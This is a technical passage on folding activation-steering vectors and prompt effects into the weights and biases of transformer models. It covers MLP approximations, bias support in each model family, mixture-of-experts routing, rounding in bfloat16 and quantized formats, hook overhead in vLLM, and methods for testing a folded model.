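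The method works through the model layer by layer. It compares the original model reading the text with the instruction to the changed model reading the text without it, and applies a fraction of each correction. The tests use Gemma 3 1B, whose MLP is gated, so W_gate and W_up each need their own least-squares fit. W_down has no bias, so another least-squares fit approximates the mean vector with a change to W_down itself. This step adds its own error because a matrix generally cannot add an exact constant, as the section on steering vectors showed.

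| Task | Original model with the instruction (%) | Changed model without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three single-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a French word | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate a Spanish word | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning to the right answer. The arithmetic result is the best score over ten update steps on 20 test problems, which is a generous measure. On a detoxification task, the changed model cut the toxicity of sentences from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the instruction, but preserved their meaning slightly less well (a similarity score of 62 against 68).

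The last experiment stores new facts in the model. The instruction contains a made-up dictionary of up to 32 entries, and the changed model has to look up entries without the dictionary in its prompt.

| Entries | Same question wording as in the sample (%) | Different wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 99 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 91 | 42.7 |

The original model, with the dictionary in its prompt, scored 100% at every size. The drop in the last column is consistent with fitting to too few tokens, since the weight change would then reproduce the prompt's effect on inputs like those in the sample but lose much of it on others. The experiments always use the vector and the matrices together, so they do not show how well a constant vector would work alone.

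Zhu and Zhu find a related limit when replacing a prompt token with a shift in activations. They prove that, under mild conditions, a shift at one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head as an extra prompt token. But the shift depends on the hidden state of the attending token. The same shift also works for certain other hidden states, and outside that set the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts generally shrink the set. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, errors tended to be larger with more prompt tokens and with more steered tokens.

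### Fine-tuning and steering to first order

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares steering with fine-tuning for a gated MLP. Write g = W_gate h and u = W_up h for the two branches, so that the hidden units are m = φ(g) ⊙ u and the output is W_down m. Adding a small Δh to the MLP's input changes the output by approximately

```
W_down [ φ'(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_gate Δh)  +  φ(g) ⊙ (W_up Δh) ]
```

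Small changes to the three matrices change it by approximately

```
(ΔW_down) m
+ W_down [ φ'(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_gate h)  +  φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_up h) ]
```

The expressions in brackets have the same form, with W Δh in one and ΔW h in the other. The term (ΔW_down)m has no counterpart in the steering formula, because steering the MLP's input changes only the input to W_down. Steering after the MLP can supply this term, and the paper uses this to argue for steering later in the block.

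If the edit comes before the MLP's input norm, Δh is the small change from the RMSNorm formula above, multiplied by the gain.

The brackets match term by term only if one vector Δh satisfies both W_gate Δh = ΔW_gate h and W_up Δh = ΔW_up h. The MLP has more hidden units than the stream has coordinates, so there are more equations than unknowns and usually no solution. However, if Δh can be different for every token, some Δh can often produce the whole output change, including (ΔW_down)m, though it may have to be so large that the first-order formulas no longer apply.

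Even if the weight changes matched a steering vector perfectly, that vector could still vary with the activation h. For example, with W_gate = 1 and W_up = 3, the weight changes ΔW_gate = 0.1 and ΔW_up = 0.3 have the same effect as adding 0.1 to h when h = 1, but adding 0.2 when h = 2.

The rule for the best constant also applies here. The change (ΔW_down)m varies with the vector of hidden units m, and the bias that best replaces it is (ΔW_down)m̄, where m̄ is the average of m. For the rank-one change baᵀ that Meral and colleagues describe as a steering vector of varying strength, the best bias is b multiplied by the average strength.

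### An edit that also acts on the skip path

The edit that *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* trains is not a constant vector. After each block, it replaces the stream h with

h + W₂φ(W₁h),

where W₁ maps h to a few numbers (eight in the main tests) and W₂ maps them back. In the main experiments φ is the identity, so the edit multiplies the stream by M = I + W₂W₁. As with other matrix edits on the stream, the skip path has no matrix to absorb M.

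Doubling the output of a one-dimensional block that computes x + ReLU(x) cannot be folded exactly into the weight on the ReLU. The doubled output is 2x + 2ReLU(x), while changing the weight to w gives x + w·ReLU(x). These agree at x = 1 if w = 3, but at x = −1 the first is −2 and the second is −1 for every w.

A bias and a matrix together can approximate such an edit better than a constant alone. If δ is what the edit adds and m is the input to W_down, ordinary linear regression of δ on m gives the best ΔW_down, and the bias is δ̄ − ΔW_down m̄. The remaining error is the part of δ's variance that m cannot predict linearly. In the ReLU example, m is zero for every negative x, so it cannot be used to predict how δ varies there.

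The state-dependent edit works well when it runs as extra code. In reinforcement learning on school maths problems, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 10.2% to 84.3%, while LoRA reached 81.5%. On open-ended instructions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.0% with the linear edit and 11.5% with full fine-tuning, a difference within the statistical error.

The paper also trains a version with one constant vector per layer. These vectors can be folded into biases if the training code adds them at every token. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

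| Model | Constant vector | Rank-one edit that depends on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

(The accuracies listed for Llama-3.1-8B imply −1.4 for the constant vector, so one of the published differences is probably a misprint.)

Making the vector constant does not lower the average score on Llama-3.2-1B, but it lowers the score on Gemma by over three points. Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen3 4B with constant vectors scores 65.3% on ListOps, a test with long nested calculations, compared with 77.1% for full fine-tuning and 74.0% for the rank-eight edit. On the other five tasks, the constant vectors average 1.7 points below full fine-tuning.

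Unlike most earlier steering methods, these experiments steer after the skip connection and at every layer. The paper acknowledges that its results do not separate the effects of these two changes, and that it did not study side effects such as worse behaviour on unfamiliar text.

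## Running the folded model: missing parameters, rounding and speed

Every shift in the preceding sections, exact or approximate, becomes a bias. A model's family determines whether it has a parameter for that bias and, if not, how much work it takes to add one.

### Bias slots by model family

| Model | Query, key, value | Attention output | MLP gate and up | MLP down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | no | no | no | no |
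| Qwen2.5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Qwen3 | no | no | no | no |
| Gemma 3 | no | no | no | no |
| OLMo 2 | no | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | no | no | no |
| gpt-oss | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Of these models, only gpt-oss has biases on the layers that write to the residual stream, so only it can store a steering vector without a new parameter. Hugging Face's *GptOss* page lists attention biases as on by default, while its *Transformers documentation* lists Llama's as off. Qwen2.5's biases can hold a shift in the queries, keys or values, but not one in the residual stream.

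DeepSeek's router can also have a parameter with "bias" in its name. In the model code that Hugging Face hosts, this parameter stores one correction number per expert, and the router has no ordinary bias. The correction numbers help decide which experts process a token, so the parameter cannot hold a steering vector.

Raschka calls bias-free layers an empirical choice rather than a mathematical requirement. Adding biases back is mathematically possible, but the software has to support them.

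### Adding a missing bias

Hugging Face's Transformers library builds a Llama model from a configuration file, where the setting `attention_bias` adds biases to the query, key, value and output projections together. The commit *add mlp bias for llama models (#30031)* added `mlp_bias`, which does the same for the gate, up and down projections. Neither setting can add a bias to just one projection. Folding a steering vector v into the down projection therefore means switching on `mlp_bias`, storing v in the down projection's bias and setting the gate and up biases to zero.

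In a Llama model with 32 layers, width 4,096 and 11,008 hidden units, the down-projection biases hold 131,072 numbers and the unused biases hold 704,512 zeros. Together they add about 0.01% to the model's size. For Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, the library has no such setting for the MLP, so the fold requires modified model code, which must be distributed with the checkpoint.

vLLM is a widely used open-source engine for serving language models. Its own Llama code reads the same two settings. It can also run models through their Transformers code, and in that case vLLM copies whatever biases it finds. It merges the gate and up projections into one faster multiplication only if both have a bias or both lack one. If a fold puts a bias on W_up alone, adding a bias of zeros to W_gate preserves the merge.

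llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has its own file format. Its loader for Llama models treats biases as optional, so the converted file only has to contain them. Support varies for other architectures.

Specialized code may not support biases, even for models that have them. The GitHub user vshortt73 found that a fast CPU routine for mixture-of-experts models did not handle the expert biases of gpt-oss-120B, and proposed an extension that adds support for them. If a program ignores a bias, it also omits any edit folded into it, so a folded file can load without errors even though the edit has no effect.

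The same proposal describes an activation function in gpt-oss that multiplies the gate branch by (u + 1) instead of by the up branch u, which changes one of the earlier rules for gated MLPs. Scaling the hidden unit by s then requires replacing u with su + s − 1, which the rows of W_up and their bias could absorb. But the model also clamps values at ±7, and a rescaled branch would reach the clamp at a different point. The scale should therefore go into the columns of W_down, which are applied after the clamp and the multiplication.

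### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token and adds up their outputs y_e with weights g_e. Adding v to the output bias of every expert gives

sum of g_e(y_e + v) = (sum of g_e y_e) + v × (sum of g_e),

where the sums run over the chosen experts. As with value shifts in attention, the result is a shift of exactly v only if the weights sum to one.

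In gpt-oss, the weights of the four chosen experts sum to one because the router applies a softmax to their scores. The larger model has 128 experts per layer, and the fold must add v to the bias of every expert because the router may choose any of them.

DeepSeek-V3 normalizes the weights of the chosen experts and then multiplies them by 2.5, so a new bias on each expert would have to be v/2.5 to add v in total. Some other models leave these weights unnormalized, so the total varies by token. If one token has weights 0.3 and 0.2 and another has 0.5 and 0.3, a bias of v on each expert adds 0.5v to the first token and 0.8v to the second.

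Many of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token. If the model adds the shared expert's output directly, v can go into that expert's bias, regardless of routing. But vLLM's conversion code allows for models that multiply this output by a sigmoid gate. The gate depends on the token, so it would scale v by a varying amount.

Gemma 4 has a further obstacle. In MaxText, Google's library for training language models, the layer normalizes the routed experts' combined output before adding the shared experts' output. A bias in the routed experts would go through that norm, with the effects already described for output norms.

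When the shift can't be folded into any expert, adding a new bias after the experts' outputs are combined is still exact. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, applies its runtime edit at this point. It also accounts for how vLLM keeps a layer's output and the rest of the residual stream in separate tensors. A shift can be added to either tensor, but adding it to both would double it. Any edit that depends on the stream, such as a projection, must be computed from their sum.

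In vLLM's code, DeepSeek-V4's residual stream is several times as wide per token as the hidden state. A steering vector with the hidden state's width therefore doesn't define an edit until someone specifies how to apply it to the wider stream, and the simple rule for the down-projection's bias doesn't automatically apply.

### Tied embeddings

In a model with tied embeddings, scaling the embedding table to change only the input also changes the output scores. Suppose two vocabulary items have embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the final hidden state is (1, 1). Both items score 3. Multiplying the first coordinate of each embedding by 2 to scale the input changes the scores to 4 and 6.

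Storing two tables solves the problem, but it can substantially increase the size of a small model. Llama-3.2-1B has 128,256 vocabulary items and a width of 2,048, so a second table adds 263 million parameters to a model with about 1.24 billion. Llama's default configuration and gpt-oss already keep the tables separate.

The tie can also cause errors in automatic merging. PEFT is Hugging Face's library for training and merging small model updates, such as LoRA and (IA)³. Li and colleagues report that, by default, it does not faithfully merge an update to one side of a tied table. The option that enforces the tie, `ensure_weight_tying`, is off unless the user enables it.

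### Rounding in bfloat16

Most checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, its numbers are 1/128 apart, so rounding changes a number by at most 1/256, or about 0.4%. The 0.4% limit also applies to larger and smaller numbers, except extremely small ones.

Folding a scale multiplies each affected weight and rounds the result. Powers of two are exact, because they change only the number's exponent. Other factors usually aren't, and factors very close to one give especially uneven results:

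| Original weight | Exact result after scaling by 1.003 | Stored result | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0030 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8984 | 1.9041 | 1.9063 | 0.41% |

The intended change was 0.3% for both. Rounding errors do not fully average out when a layer adds thousands of products. If the products have random signs, their sum partly cancels just as the errors do, so a typical rounding error of about 0.16% per weight gives an error of about 0.16% in the layer's output.

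Rounding the folded weights is no reason to prefer a runtime scale on accuracy grounds, since runtime code also rounds its results to bfloat16. But the rounding error in folded weights is permanent and can accumulate with repeated folding. Li and colleagues note this problem for low-precision merges in general. It is safest to keep the original weights and compute every new version from them in higher precision, rather than rescale a file that already contains an earlier edit. PEFT issues a warning that undoing an (IA)³ merge can be inaccurate.

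Storing a shift as a new bias leaves the weights unchanged, though bfloat16 still rounds the shift's entries by up to 0.4%. Adding the shift v to an existing bias can lose more precision. Just above 8, bfloat16 numbers are 1/16 apart, so adding 0.01 to a bias of 8 has no effect. Keeping the shift in a separate bias, or storing the combined bias in 32 bits, avoids this.

The order of additions also affects the result. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 256, the MLP adds 0.5 and the steering vector adds 0.8, so the exact sum is 257.3. Bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart at this size. A hook, a function the software calls after a layer has run, adds 0.8 after the MLP's 0.5 has already been rounded away. The 0.8 is then rounded away too, and the result stays at 256. The folded model first adds 0.5 and 0.8, then adds their sum to 256 and rounds to 258, which is closer to the exact sum. Two correct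 implementations can therefore give different results in bfloat16.

### Quantized weights

Quantized weights have far fewer possible values. In a simple 4-bit scheme, each row stores small integers and one multiplier. The weights (0.3, −0.7, 0.5) become the integers (3, −7, 5) with multiplier 0.1.

Scaling this whole row by 1.5 changes the multiplier to 0.15 and leaves the integers unchanged, so the folded weights stay on the quantization grid. Scaling only the first column by 1.5 changes the first weight to 0.45, which is off the grid because it would need the integer 4.5. A projection that mixes rows has the same problem in nearly every entry.

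Current formats complicate even the row rule. vLLM loads the gpt-oss experts in MXFP4, where each group of 32 four-bit numbers shares a multiplier that must be a power of two. A row scale of 2 or 0.5 fits this format, but 1.5 generally does not. *DeepSeek-V4* checkpoints store ordinary linear layers in blocks of 8-bit numbers and experts in 4 or 8 bits. If several rows share a block's multiplier, a row scale can go into it only if all those rows need the same scale, even when that scale is a power of two.

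The usual 8-bit floating-point format for weights has only four significant binary digits, so re-rounding can change a number by up to about 6%. Li and colleagues point out that an exact merge into a quantized model is possible, but the merged weights usually no longer fit the quantized format, and a merge that stays in the format loses information. They name one exception, QA-LoRA, which keeps its updates constant within each quantization group. PEFT warns that merging LoRA into 4-bit or 8-bit layers may change the generated text because of rounding.

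It is better to fold the edit into the high-precision weights before quantizing them. Quantization then treats the edited weights like any others, though it is still inexact. If only quantized weights are available, a shift has a clear advantage over a scale, because the bias can stay in high precision and the 4-bit matrix doesn't change.

### Arithmetic and overhead

Adding one vector at each of 32 layers of width 4,096 takes 131,072 additions per token, while the matrices of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model require about 6.6 billion multiplications. For a vector at a single layer, Bao and colleagues estimate an overhead of 0.000032% on Llama2-7B, compared with 0.41% per generated token for keeping a 100-token instruction in the prompt. Vectors at all 32 layers would add about 0.001%.

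Measured slowdowns are thousands of times larger. A GPU runs a model as a sequence of small programs called kernels. *Foundry* (2026), a system for starting model servers faster, explains that generating text uses many short kernels, so the CPU time spent launching them can become a large part of the total time. Engines avoid much of this launch time by recording the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and launching it as a unit. A hook adds kernels and Python calls, and it may prevent the engine from using the graph.

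Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed timings in *EasySteer*. They built steering into vLLM and tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers on an NVIDIA A6000. Their steering vectors contained only zeros, so the extra code ran without changing the answers. The table shows the loss in tokens per second relative to plain vLLM. In the batched tests, the engine adjusted the batch size continuously.

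| Edit | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batched, up to 128 tokens | Batched, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All 28 layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

With several vectors, the system keeps 81% to 91% of the baseline's speed on batches, but only 66% to 77% on a single request. The paper's introduction gives the higher range without limiting it to batches.

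The first edited layer adds far more delay than any other. For a short single request, plain vLLM takes 14.8 milliseconds per token. Editing one layer adds 1.7 milliseconds, and editing the other 27 adds another 2.3 in total, or less than 0.1 each. If the additions themselves caused the delay, every layer would slow the model equally, so most of the delay must come from the surrounding software.

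Even the baseline seems to spend much of its time on such overhead. An A6000 can read the model's roughly 3 gigabytes of weights in about 4 milliseconds, but the baseline takes 14.8 milliseconds per token. The percentages could therefore differ on a server with a better-optimized baseline.

How much steering slows generation depends on the setting. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) timed vector steering in three diffusion language models, which process a whole sequence at every step. At batch size 1, generation took 1.00 to 1.03 times as long with steering as without it, probably because an extra addition is a small part of the computation in each step. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers features in a vision-language model, reports 847 milliseconds with steering and 839 without it for a set of ten questions. This 1% difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Installing the hooks took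 2.9 seconds, once per session.

A projection at runtime costs more. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, removes four directions associated with gender bias from the outputs of 20 attention heads. On a single GPU with a fixed batch size, this slowed BERT and GPT-2 by about 7% and their smaller distilled versions by up to 11%. The edit is the same for every token, so it folds. If the rows of V hold a head's four perpendicular unit directions, the new slice of the output projection is

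W_O^k(I − VᵀV).

The folded slice has the same shape as the old one, so the slowdown would disappear.

None of these studies timed a folded model. If the edit is folded into existing parameters, the model should run at its original speed, because the GPU performs the same operations on arrays of the same size. A new bias adds a little computation and memory. Matrix-multiplication routines can often add the bias before they write their result to memory, and vLLM's linear layers can also postpone it and combine it with a later operation. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the biases on W_down take up 262 kilobytes in bfloat16, while the weights take up over 13 gigabytes.

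Hooks are also getting faster. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) build the steering operation into the engine's CUDA graphs and describe the remaining slowdown as small. Ordinary PyTorch hooks in their system run only with the graphs switched off. The choice of engine can affect speed more than the hook does. In its developers' tests, *vLLM-Lens*, a similar plug-in, was 8.1 times faster than ordinary Transformers code at extracting activations from a 30-billion-parameter model. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, but that figure includes copying activations out of the model, which steering doesn't require.

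### What folding gives up

If the inference engine supports steering well, speed is a weak reason to fold. The stronger reasons are that a folded model runs in software without steering support, and that nobody can forget to switch the edit on. Hooks can also fail in less obvious ways. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that vLLM may omit the steering hook when it recomputes part of a request's key-value cache. A folded model recomputes the cache with the edit included.

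Folding an edit into the model gives up control over individual requests, because a stored bias applies to every request in a batch. Runtime code can give each request its own edit, as with the vectors of (IA)³. *vLLM-Lens* finds the tokens that belong to each request and edits only those. Ko and colleagues let each request set its own vector, strength and layers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, uses a table with one row per request. A row of zeros leaves that request unsteered, so steered and unsteered versions can run in the same batch.

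Serving many edits from folded models also requires a full copy of the model for each edit. A server could instead keep one copy and swap its biases between batches, but then requests with different edits could not share a batch. Looking up a separate bias for each request would solve this, but that is the same as runtime steering.

Many servers reuse the stored keys and values of a prompt that several requests share. With runtime steering, the server must keep separate caches for requests that steer the prompt and requests that do not.

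Folding therefore suits an edit whose strength is settled and that every user of the model should receive. A hook is more practical when the strength is still being tuned or when only some requests need the edit. A hook can also be used to tune the edit before the final vector is added to the bias.

### Testing a folded model

A good test separates mistakes in the fold from rounding. It starts with one copy of the original weights, converted to 64-bit numbers, and computes three sets of output scores (logits) for the same prompts:

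```
A = logits of the original model with the hook
B = logits of the original model without the hook
C = logits of the folded model without the hook

error  = largest |A − C| over all tokens and vocabulary items
effect = largest |A − B| over all tokens and vocabulary items
```

The error should be tiny and the effect should be much larger. If the test checked only the error, it would pass even if the hook never ran and the fold changed nothing.

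The fold has to happen in 64 bits too, because loading a folded file already saved in bfloat16 would add rounding errors to the result. A 64-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 64 gigabytes, but the first test can use a tiny model of the same architecture with random weights, because an exact fold works for any weights. The biases and gains should be random as well. If every bias is zero and every gain is one, as in many newly created models, the test cannot detect a fold that fails to scale a bias or apply a gain.

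Both models should run with dropout off, the same batch and the same attention code. The Llama code in the Transformers library converts numbers to 32 bits inside the norms and the softmax, even if the weights have 64 bits. These conversions will limit the test's precision unless they are changed.

The prompts should vary in length and content, and the comparison should include every token, especially the first. Comparing only the generated text is too weak, since two models can generate the same text while their scores differ. A shift folded into a tied embedding table adds the same constant to every score at a given token position, so in that case the test should compare log-probabilities, where the constant cancels, instead of raw scores.

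A second run should generate text with the key-value cache on. This can reveal a hook that edits activations only at prompt tokens or only at generated tokens. If the hooked and folded models disagree, comparing their residual streams after each block shows where they first differ, provided the edit and its fold act within the same block. A fold that rotates or rescales the stream changes these values by design, so the test has to undo that change before comparing them.

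The size of a rounding error depends on the model, so no single cutoff suits every test. Comparing the disagreement in 32-bit and 64-bit runs works better. A 64-bit number has 29 more significant binary digits than a 32-bit one, so each rounding step is about 500 million times finer. If the disagreement comes from rounding, it should be much smaller in the 64-bit run. If it stays about the same, the fold is wrong.

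Once the fold passes, the final file needs a separate test in the precision and engine that will serve it. A useful test runs the folded and hooked models at the same low precision and measures how far each model's scores are from the 64-bit scores in A. If the two differences are similar in size, folding has added no noticeable rounding error.
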